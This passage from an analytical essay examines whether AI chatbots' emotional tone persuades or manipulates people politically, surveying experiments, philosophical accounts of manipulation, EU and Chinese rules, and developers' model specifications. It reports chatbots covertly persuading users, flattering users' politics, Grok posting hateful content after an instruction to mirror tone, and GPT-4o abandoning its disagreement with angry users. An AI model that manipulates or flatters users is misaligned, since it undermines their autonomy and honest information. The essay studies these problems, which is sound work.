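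If the AI's effect faded at a steady rate, it kept about 83% of its size each month. Someone who had a similar conversation every month would then eventually shift five or six times as much as after a single conversation. But in the *Science* experiments, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and at that rate the eventual shift would be just 1.7 times the single effect. Both results could be right if views slip back quickly at first and slowly afterwards, in which case the eventual shift would be between those two estimates.

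The formula also assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the chatbot repeats itself. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

The eight-week experiment comes closest to testing whether effects accumulate, and it found no sign that they do. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no upward trend. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against accumulation over years, because even the more exposed group averaged only about two short persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

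### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, report that people who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. This figure is an average of two very different kinds of conversation, so it may not be good evidence that ordinary conversation changes minds.

The experiment involved 1,523 Americans and proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked models that leaned left or right on it. They instructed some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants talked to a model for three minutes and then said whether they supported the proposal.

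The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The models instructed to argue were 10.6 points more persuasive, and the average effect came entirely from them.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. The odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.17. If odds ratios convert to percentage points here as they do for the pooled result, the top of that interval is about 1.4 points, slightly more than the covert chatbot's estimated effect on a vote about UBI. Natural conversation could therefore have as large an effect as the covert chatbot without this experiment detecting it. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that repeated use could renew or compound a small shift, but present this as an open question.

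The result says even less about tone, because models that behave naturally probably seldom sound alarmed or indignant.

### What users are shown

Audits suggest that a chatbot's slant partly follows the user's own politics.

The pre-election audit of people's own ChatGPT accounts, described on CITP Blog, found that answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone, though their summary gives no figure for it. All these results are preliminary.

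Bisbee and colleagues found much stronger accommodation, probably because their simulated users were told to debate the chatbot and win it over, which few people do while looking up a candidate. Ten extra rounds of conversation added only about 0.016 to a measure of how similar the two sides' messages were, on which averages ranged from about 0.70 to 0.79.

Subtler cues can also change an assistant's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 artificial conversations that began with small talk revealing the user's politics. Grok then accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, even on gun control, when the user had revealed no view on the subject. Penn State describes a study that found a similar effect in real use. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives, and the context from their conversations made four of the five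 models tested more agreeable.

If chatbots lean towards each user's side, the opposing shifts in opinion will partly cancel out in a referendum result. The chatbots could still harden views on both sides, as sycophancy seems to do in some experiments.

### From one estimate to an electorate

Still, a developer could tell its chatbot to push everyone the same way. Imagine a referendum on UBI with ten million voters, and assume that:

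1. 30% of voters use the chatbot as much as the participants in the eight-week experiment did.
2. It argues for UBI with all of them. In the experiment, it argued against whatever each person already thought.
3. It moves their votes by 1 percentage point on average, including the votes of people who were already sympathetic, whom the experiment did not test in this way.
4. The effect lasts until polling day, nobody stops using the chatbot, and no rival campaign or chatbot responds.

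Then:

**votes moved = 10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 30,000**

That is 0.3% of the vote. Each switched vote also takes one from the other side, so the switches could overturn a defeat by up to 0.6 percentage points. The uncertainty is much larger than the estimate, since the confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from 48,000 votes lost to 111,000 gained. Most of the assumptions also favour a larger effect. Few people have ten conversations a week with a chatbot that steers them towards economics, and a real campaign would meet opposition. But a developer could train its model to be more persuasive instead of just giving it an instruction.

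Tone alone could account for only part of those 30,000 votes, and nobody has measured how much. The closest evidence comes from *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026). In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a chatbot argued against people's most polarized views, either firmly or in a receptive manner that acknowledged their position and sometimes included questions. Arguing made people's views less extreme than a nonpolitical chat did. Hruschka and Appel report that, compared with the firm manner, the receptive one led to warmer feelings towards opponents, more intellectual humility and more willingness to talk again, but they do not report a larger change in views on the issue.

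Cheng and colleagues found no effect of style in their experiment on personal conflicts, though they probably would have detected one a quarter as large as the effect of taking the person's side. The plan for the experiment in the previous section used a hypothetical effect of 0.03 standard deviations for indignant wording, about a twelfth of the 0.36 from an overt conversation. Tone's share of the effect is therefore plausibly between zero and a quarter. A share of one-twelfth would be 2,500 votes out of ten million.

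That guess assumes tone loses as much of its effect in everyday use as argument does. Tone might lose less, because every political answer has a tone, while a chatbot can present an argument only when the conversation allows it. But tone can only affect users who ask about the policy, and they are probably the people most interested in politics, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

### What a long-term study of tone would have to record

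A proper test would randomly give users a calm, warm or alarmed default tone for many months while holding the chatbot's claims as constant as possible. The researchers would need to record:

- the claims, stance and tone of every political answer
- how often each user raises politics, and how angry or worried the user sounds, since the model may respond to that
- what users feel soon after a political answer, and whether the policy or the chatbot caused the feeling
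- their support for several policies every few weeks, including for some months after the tone returns to normal
- who stops using the chatbot, because if people who dislike its tone leave, the ones who remain will look more persuaded than users in general.

Such a study would probably need tens or hundreds of thousands of participants. The eight-week experiment, with 2,566 people answering the final survey, measured its covert effect with a standard error of 0.018, so the smallest shift it could reliably detect was about 0.05 standard deviations (2.8 × 0.018). With the same design, detecting an effect of tone a twelfth the size of the covert effect, or about 0.003, would take around 800,000 people, and detecting one a quarter the size would take about 90,000. Only a company with a popular chatbot could easily reach that many users, and it would already have records of their conversations.

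## When does an emotional appeal become manipulation?

Whether a tone is manipulative doesn't depend only on how much it influences people. A doctor who sounds worried about a lump may change her patient's mind completely and do nothing wrong, but a salesman who invents a crisis has done something wrong even if nobody buys. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no real choice, but they disagree about what sets manipulation apart.

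Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should double its budget for famine relief. It could give a flat answer:

> About 40 people a day are dying in the famine, most of them children under five. Deaths have been falling since food convoys got through in March. The government should double the budget to pay for more convoys.

It could give a sorrowful one:

> About 40 people a day are dying in this famine and, heartbreakingly, most of them are children under five. Thankfully, deaths have been falling since food convoys got through in March. A bigger budget would pay for more convoys, so the government should double it.

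Or it could give an alarmed one:

> This famine is a ticking bomb. About 40 people a day are dying, most of them children under five. Deaths have been falling since food convoys got through in March, but we should be terrified of what comes next. A bigger budget would pay for more convoys, so the government must double it before it's too late.

If the figures are right and nobody has any reason to expect deaths to rise again, sorrow fits the facts. Some urgency does too, because 40 people a day are still dying, but terror of what comes next does not. "Ticking bomb" also suggests that things are about to get much worse, so the alarm comes partly from what the answer implies as well as from its tone. But the answer contains no false figure, so it isn't a plain case of deception.

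### Getting round the reader's reason

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advert would if it made people buy a drink without noticing the message. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that this definition is too narrow. Guilt trips and emotional blackmail don't bypass reason completely, since the victim can think about them, often at length. None of the three famine answers would count as manipulative under this definition either.

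A looser definition counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. Under this definition, the sorrowful answer is as manipulative as the alarmed one, because "heartbreakingly" gives the reader no extra reason to support the budget. But the definition would also cover graphic pictures of lungs damaged by smoking, at least when shown to someone who already knows the risks. It would even cover asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys.

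The natural reply is that feelings can be part of good reasoning. Someone who reads that 40 people a day are dying and feels nothing has arguably missed something relevant to the budget. This reply justifies the sorrowful answer, but it doesn't explain which emotional appeals are manipulative.

Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. He thinks a manipulator uses people's reasoning to stop them from responding properly to their reasons. A reader of the alarmed answer may reason well from the fear it gives her. Renzo also counts as manipulation some cases where people do the right thing for the wrong reason. So even if doubling the budget is right, a chatbot that deliberately used baseless terror to get her to support it would have manipulated her.

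### Feelings that don't fit the facts

Noggle's own account, from 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of certain ideals for their state of mind. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. The sorrowful answer is therefore fine, and the alarmed one is manipulative if whoever shaped it thought the alarm unwarranted. Anthropic has adopted a similar standard for Claude, which is supposed to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

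That "if" is hard to apply to a chatbot. In Noggle's original version, a campaigner who is sincerely terrified doesn't manipulate anyone by spreading her terror. But it is unclear whether a language model considers any emotion suitable or unsuitable, and its developers may never have thought about famine. Some philosophers avoid the problem by asking whether the emotion really is unsuitable, whatever the influencer thinks. Michael Klenk instead describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. On that view, a developer could be at fault for rewarding a model whenever users keep reading and never checking whether the resulting alarm fits the facts.

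Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share, which makes them harder for a chatbot to meet. If chatbots feel nothing, even a sorrowful answer about a famine breaks this rule. But the rule makes most sense as protection against cynical speakers, and a reader has little to complain about if the famine warrants her sorrow.

The best-known objection to Noggle's account is that some manipulation doesn't seem to produce any faulty state of mind. A teenager who nags her parents for a phone needn't make them believe or feel anything inappropriate. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, accepts that the account handles many standard cases but argues that it ultimately fails. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. If a chatbot kept asking for a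 donation until the user gave money she knew she couldn't spare, it would have induced that mistake. The reply is less convincing about the parents, who may sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues think manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

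The alarmed famine answer probably isn't manipulative in this sense. The reader may not realise at first that the wording frightened her more than the death toll did, but she could find out by reading it again. Now suppose the chatbot has learned from past conversations that she gives in when she is sad, and picks the sorrowful answer for that reason. She can see that the answer is sorrowful but not why the chatbot chose it, so the same words become manipulative. Even the flat answer could be manipulative if the chatbot had secretly chosen it because she trusts people who sound detached.

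Guilt trips and nagging are also a problem for this account because they are usually obvious. Some philosophers reply that manipulators still hide their intentions. They often do, but a nagging teenager's intention is obvious too.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, instead of inferring this from the definition of manipulation. In the eight-week experiment on a universal basic income, for example, the chatbot's covert arguments barely changed attitudes, so most users probably did not lose much control over their opinions. Using the chatbot on people who had not agreed to join a study could still wrong them, since an attempt at manipulation can be wrong even if it fails.

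### Judging the process instead of the result

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer an account designed for chatbots. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They call an AI's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
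2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's independence of mind or the quality of their decisions.

None of these conditions requires an intention, so they can be applied without establishing whether a model has one. El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its result. Sound arguments can have bad results, as when someone persuades a parent to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. Manipulation harms people through the process even when the result is good, so the alarmed answer would harm the reader even if the bigger budget saved thousands of lives.

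They list stimulating negative emotions as a manipulative strategy and give fearmongering as the example. Read literally, that covers the sorrowful answer as well as the alarmed one. But they also accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account, so they would probably object only to the alarmed answer.

A harder problem is that vivid writing nearly always exploits some bias. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 and asked them to give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for people who read statistics about millions. If the sorrowful answer accurately described one dying child, it would exploit this bias. El-Sayed and colleagues could reply that their definition also requires manipulation to make the reader's decision worse, and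 that this answer doesn't. But that depends on whether people give too much after reading about the girl or too little after reading the statistics, which the definition doesn't settle.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise is healthy and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

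### When a calm answer misleads

An emotion can be too weak for the facts as well as too strong. In *The Moralistic Fallacy*, D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) distinguish between whether an emotion is the right kind for its object and whether it is the right strength. Sorrow is the right kind of response to any famine, but anger is the right kind only if someone is to blame, such as an army that blocked food convoys.

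Anger can be the right response even when it does no good. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, starts from a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative William F. Buckley. Buckley accepted that black Americans had suffered terrible injustice but warned that their anger would be counterproductive. Srinivasan replies that counterproductive anger can still be justified. Getting angry is a way of appreciating an injustice, so people who have to suppress their anger to get results lose something of value.

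If a chatbot reports in a flat tone that an army starved a province, a reader who knows nothing about the war may conclude that the starvation was a minor matter. A developer who chose that tone to keep readers from caring would be manipulating them by Noggle's standards.

It doesn't follow that the chatbot should try to make her angry. Srinivasan also thinks that a person's anger is apt only if she is angry because of the fact that justifies it. Someone angry because an answer sounded angry, and not because the army blocked the food, would fail that test. Fakhoury (2021) argues in *Oppositional Anger* that the test is mistaken, so this isn't settled. A flat answer also leaves readers free to react emotionally on their own, as most people probably can when they read that children are dying.

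Asking whether an emotion is fitting works better for famine than for most political issues, because almost everyone agrees that children's deaths are terrible. In the rent cap example, people disagree about whether a shortage of flats would be infuriating or merely unfortunate, partly because they disagree about what landlords and tenants owe each other. A chatbot that picks a "fitting" tone for its answer about the rent cap therefore takes a side in that disagreement.

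A calm tone is also a choice. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because every choice needs some frame. Noggle answers this well in his encyclopedia entry. He points out that a man on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump his rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, every AI answer has to have some tone, but a developer who picks one because it wins people over still has to justify the choice.

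### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act borrows from several of these accounts but doesn't adopt any of them. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, and an online copy, *Prohibited AI practices*, had the same wording in August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which a system must meet for the ban to apply. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding.

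| Condition | The Commission's reading | Does the alarmed famine answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | General-purpose chatbots count | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | A model may learn such techniques without anyone intending it. Merely incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions | Possibly |
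| The technique materially distorts behaviour, or aims to | People become substantially less able to make an informed decision, and decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | Probably not |
| The behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Mainly physical, psychological, financial or economic harm | No |

Under the guidelines, a system can manipulate people through their emotions. For example, it might play sounds or show images that make people anxious. A companion app might use emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions and make them dependent on it, which could lead to suicide. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it is wider than the hidden-influence account.

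Appealing to emotion is not illegal in itself. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that the guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to both reason and emotions as long as it explains the AI system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot secretly instructed to promote a policy would not fit that description, but it would break Article 5(1)(a) only if it was also likely to cause significant harm.

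That last condition excludes almost all ordinary political tone from the ban. Supporting a larger aid budget doesn't injure or impoverish the reader. Tiny effects on millions of people wouldn't meet the condition either, because the European Commission considers how many people a harm affects but also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A faint slant that shifted a close referendum would therefore probably not be banned, even though the Commission accepts that distortion can affect people's opinions as well as their actions.

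Tone could contribute to a breach of the law in a more extreme case, such as a chatbot that made a user furious at a minority and encouraged him to attack its members. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the heavy fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates emotional manipulation more directly, but only in some products. Its interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Article 8 prohibits two things that bear on tone:

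- pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer
- using emotional manipulation or similar means to get users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests.

Article 10 also bars providers from designing a service to control users' psychology. If a user shows extreme emotions, the measures require the provider to generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.

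Unlike the EU's ban, Article 8 doesn't require the harm to be "significant". But the measures exclude customer service, question-answering tools and work assistants that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. An ordinary chatbot that gave the alarmed famine answer would probably be exempt, while a virtual girlfriend that used the same alarm to get a user's savings would not. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can order a company to stop providing a service.

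China's rules on AI companions do not make clear when a user's conversations with an AI become ongoing emotional interaction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that three leading Chinese companies removed user-created characters but left their general assistants unchanged. A user can still confide in a general assistant every night, and the rules offer no clear way to classify an assistant used like this.

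### Where the verdicts differ

Applied to the famine answers, the philosophical accounts give these verdicts:

| Manipulation is... | Flat answer | Sorrowful answer | Alarmed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| influence that bypasses reason completely | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| any non-rational influence | Fine | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| causing unfitting states of mind | Manipulative only if meant to stop readers caring | Fine | Manipulative, though some versions require the influencer to know the alarm is unwarranted |
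| hidden influence | Manipulative only if secretly chosen to exploit the reader | The same | The same |
| exploiting biases in a way that degrades decisions | Probably fine | Probably fine | Manipulative |

A chatbot can openly express sorrow about a famine without being manipulative under all the accounts except the version that condemns all non-rational influence. Under most of them, an appeal can be manipulative even when it serves a good cause, though many philosophers think a good enough cause can sometimes justify manipulation.

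The view that manipulation is hidden influence and the view that it is causing emotions that don't fit the facts disagree most over two cases. In the first, a chatbot tells a reader that it is using frightening language about a famine to win her over. The influence is no longer hidden, but her terror still doesn't fit the facts. In the second, the chatbot secretly chooses a sorrowful answer because she gives in when she is sad. Her sorrow fits the facts, but the influence is hidden. An auditor could detect the unwarranted alarm by comparing the answer with the evidence on the famine. To detect the tailoring, the auditor would need to know what the chatbot remembered about the reader and how its answer would have differed for someone else.

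## Should model specifications set norms for tone?

Companies that build chatbots publish model specifications, which are documents describing how they want their models to behave. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code of conduct. The rules on politics in these documents mostly concern content, such as whether an answer covers both sides of a dispute. A few are tone norms, which are rules or guidelines about the emotional character of answers.

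A plumber whose council has just introduced a £900-a-year tax on diesel vans might tell a chatbot that the council is run by crooks who rob working people, then ask whether the council should scrap the tax. A content rule could require the chatbot to give him the arguments on both sides, but it would leave open whether the chatbot should match his angry tone, soothe him or ignore his mood.

### What developers have written down

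OpenAI used to give its models fairly detailed instructions about style. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes a section called "Be approachable", which made a warm and empathetic style the default. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. It treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most of the detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

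Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the deleted passages "Love humanity" and "Be curious" used to be whole sections, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat loving humanity as a stylistic preference. He otherwise finds the new Spec similar to the old one.

OpenAI kept the rule on objectivity as a stronger default when it rewrote its rulebook. The model should approach questions objectively unless a user or business explicitly asks it to take a side. It should not assume that people want a particular perspective just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

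These two instructions don't settle how heated ChatGPT's answer to the plumber can be. ChatGPT must not assume that he wants it to argue against the tax. It can match the heat of his question if heat is a matter of style, but not if a heated answer about a tax amounts to taking his side. OpenAI's test for political bias allows a mirrored tone if the substance is neutral, which suggests that the company leans towards treating heat as style.

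Another passage in the new Spec supports the opposite view. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he will later want as a decision he has already made. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could help the plumber think calmly about the tax, but it shouldn't decide for him that he ought to calm down.

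How much a rule in the Spec matters depends on who can change it. Only OpenAI can change root-level rules. A user can override a user-level rule by saying so, and can override a guideline implicitly, for instance by writing in slang to get slang back. Users can't change OpenAI's limits on manipulation. The "red lines" in the 2025 text ruled out using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left them as they were. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also lists a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule prohibited exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group for political ends, but allowed ordinary persuasive writing, such as an essay against the van tax.

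OpenAI also commits, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to use system messages (the background instructions a model gets before a conversation) to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. This commitment doesn't cover other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has more to do with tone. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. As a rough test, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. On political topics, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people of all views. By default, Claude should give balanced information, keep its opinions on heated issues to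 itself and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

The preference for neutral terms is the closest thing to a norm for political tone in either document. It would rule out "this wretched cap" in the indignant rent-control answer, and probably "infuriating" as well. It would do less to change an answer that conveyed equally strong emotion through short, urgent sentences.

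| Developer | Rule | Does it concern tone or content? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adapt style to what people prefer | Tone | Users, through their preferences |
| OpenAI | Approach questions objectively | Mostly content | Users and businesses, by asking explicitly |
| OpenAI | No targeted or large-scale manipulation | Both | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Use neutral terms on political topics | Mostly tone | Businesses that build on Claude |
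| Anthropic | Don't exploit users' emotions against their interests | Both | Only Anthropic |

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* covers only Microsoft's in-house models. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that it bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in control, which Microsoft intends to use to guide its models from 2027. Neither reporter mentions a norm for political tone. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, proposed something close to one in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, where he argued that an AI should not claim to have feelings such as shame or jealousy. A chatbot that followed this advice could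 call the plumber's bill painful for him but couldn't say the tax made it angry. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation, so outsiders could suggest a tone norm.

Google has a default rule for the content of its Gemini app's answers, telling users that answers on contested political topics should present several points of view unless the user asks for only one.

xAI has shown how an instruction about tone can go wrong. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. When xAI apologized, it blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. One of them told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. According to xAI, this made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. Other instructions changed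 at the same time, among them one that told Grok not to fear offending people, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of mirroring. But it is an unusually clear case of a developer asking for a matching tone and getting matching content.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government has its own reasons to care about a model's tone, because it requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. President Trump set these conditions in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers also must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these conditions may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

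The order does not mention tone, and its examples are about content. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" without defining neutrality, and the only ideology it names as a threat to neutrality is diversity, equity and inclusion. An official could therefore reasonably wonder whether a model breaks the rules by sounding sorrowful about deportations or alarmed about crime.

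The order affects model specifications directly, because it lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing documents such as their system prompts, specifications and evaluations. This gives companies a reason to commit to neutrality in writing. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance also requires suppliers to give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Users will probably report answers for their tone as well as their content.

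A supplier that wants fewer complaints could flatten its model's tone, which is easier than balancing its claims. A flat tone would make a model's slant harder to notice without making the model fairer. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a developer that trains one model for all its customers may give them all the same flat tone. A procurement rule aimed at tone would also let whichever party was in power decide which feelings count as neutral. That is a good reason to keep tone norms in documents that developers write and outsiders can criticize.

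### The case for a written norm

Supporters of tone norms point out that a developer can't avoid influencing tone. Training on users' ratings shapes a model's tone even if nobody writes a norm, and without a norm nobody has to defend the result. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models also made more mistakes, so a decision about tone can have unintended consequences. In a popular chatbot, that decision affects millions of conversations.

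Outsiders can also test whether models follow a written norm, which they couldn't do if only the developer's staff knew the norm. *SpecEval* (2025) checks 16 models from six developers against more than 100 rules, partly by using each developer's own model to judge whether the developer's chatbot follows its specification. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

The same paper, however, cites OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update as a case where a model broke its own specification. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. A tone norm without a test would probably have been just as ineffective. With a test and a passing threshold, the OpenAI testers who felt something was off could have pointed to a failing score.

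Tests of written rules also have limits. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models requests that set one value against another, such as a business's interests against fairness. They found more than 70,000 cases where the models' answers diverged sharply. The models they used as judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied with OpenAI's Spec, partly because its wording could be read in several ways. "Be warm but professional" would have the same problem, so a useful tone norm needs to be narrow enough for two people to agree on whether an answer breaks it.

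### The case for regulating content alone

Critics reply that a tone norm would regulate the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues found that style made no significant difference to people's judgements when the verdict stayed the same, and in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts drove the hardening of political views. Research on everyday use suggests, as a rough estimate, that tone accounts for between none and a quarter of a chatbot's influence. If that is right, rules about claims and stance would address the remaining three quarters or more.

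They also worry that a tone norm could do harm. If a developer required calm, its model could stop telling the plumber that the council is robbing him and still list four studies against van taxes and none in favour. The answer would still be sycophantic, but it would sound like neutral expertise. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a chatbot persuaded people less once they thought it was politically biased. If a calm tone hides bias, a rule that required calm but not balance would make slanted answers more persuasive.

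This objection is a reason not to have a tone norm without a content rule, but it does not show that a tone norm adds nothing to a content rule. There is little evidence for that stronger claim. Cheng and colleagues tested warmth but not indignation, and anger is the emotion with the strongest evidence of changing policy attitudes. Content rules also miss some answers that a reasonable developer might want to prevent. For example, an answer can present both sides of the van tax fairly while repeatedly using words like "maddening", "shameless" and "disgraceful".

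A content-only approach is also difficult because developers can't always separate content from tone, as with "infuriating" in the rent-control answer. A developer who bans unsupported accusations therefore also restricts some angry language.

### Rules or judgement

Anthropic says in its constitution that it usually prefers cultivating good values and judgement to setting detailed rules. It worries that a model trained on a narrow rule will learn a broader lesson than its developer intended. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rule requiring calm could similarly teach a model that other people's anger is a problem to manage.

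That would be unfair to people who have good reason to be angry. If the council has taxed the plumber twice by mistake and refuses to refund him, a reply that calls the double charge "a source of frustration for some residents" sounds as if the council wrote it. Srinivasan argues that anger can be a way of appreciating an injustice, and this applies here even if a polite letter would get the plumber his refund sooner. Requiring calm also favors people who benefit from the way things are, because they have less to be angry about.

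The right tone also depends on context, since a little indignation suits a union newsletter but not a summary of a tax bill. No list of rules could cover every such case, and worked examples help only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The rent-control pair would be more useful, because the two answers differ almost only in tone.

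Relying on a model's judgement also has a problem, because models seem to misjudge these conversations. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o that a user was angry, it became much more likely to drop its disagreement and take no stance. A developer that relies on judgement therefore has to trust the model most where its record is poor. Outsiders would also struggle to tell good judgement from bias. If Claude sounds warmer towards an angry tenant than towards an angry landlord, Anthropic could say that the tenant's situation was worse, and nobody could prove otherwise from a single conversation.

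The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. Yet OpenAI justified that revision by citing the need for judgement, and Anthropic keeps a few firm limits. A tone norm could be a default with a stated reason, and the model could depart from the default when the reason doesn't apply. Auditors could then look for patterns across thousands of conversations while leaving the model some freedom in each one.

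### Speechwriters and blunt advisers

Some people want emotion from a chatbot. The plumber may ask for a passionate speech to give at the council meeting, or tell the chatbot to stop being so diplomatic. OpenAI lets users ask for a particular perspective, and Anthropic lets them ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, so a requested persuasive essay doesn't break them. A tone norm that blocked such requests would treat adults as unable to choose what they read.

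The speech is an easy case because the plumber knows what he asked for. It will mainly influence the people at the meeting, who will judge it as a speech by a plumber, and he is entitled to be as angry as he likes. If he asked for 500 versions, each tailored to the fears of a different neighbour, OpenAI's rule against targeted manipulation would be the relevant one.

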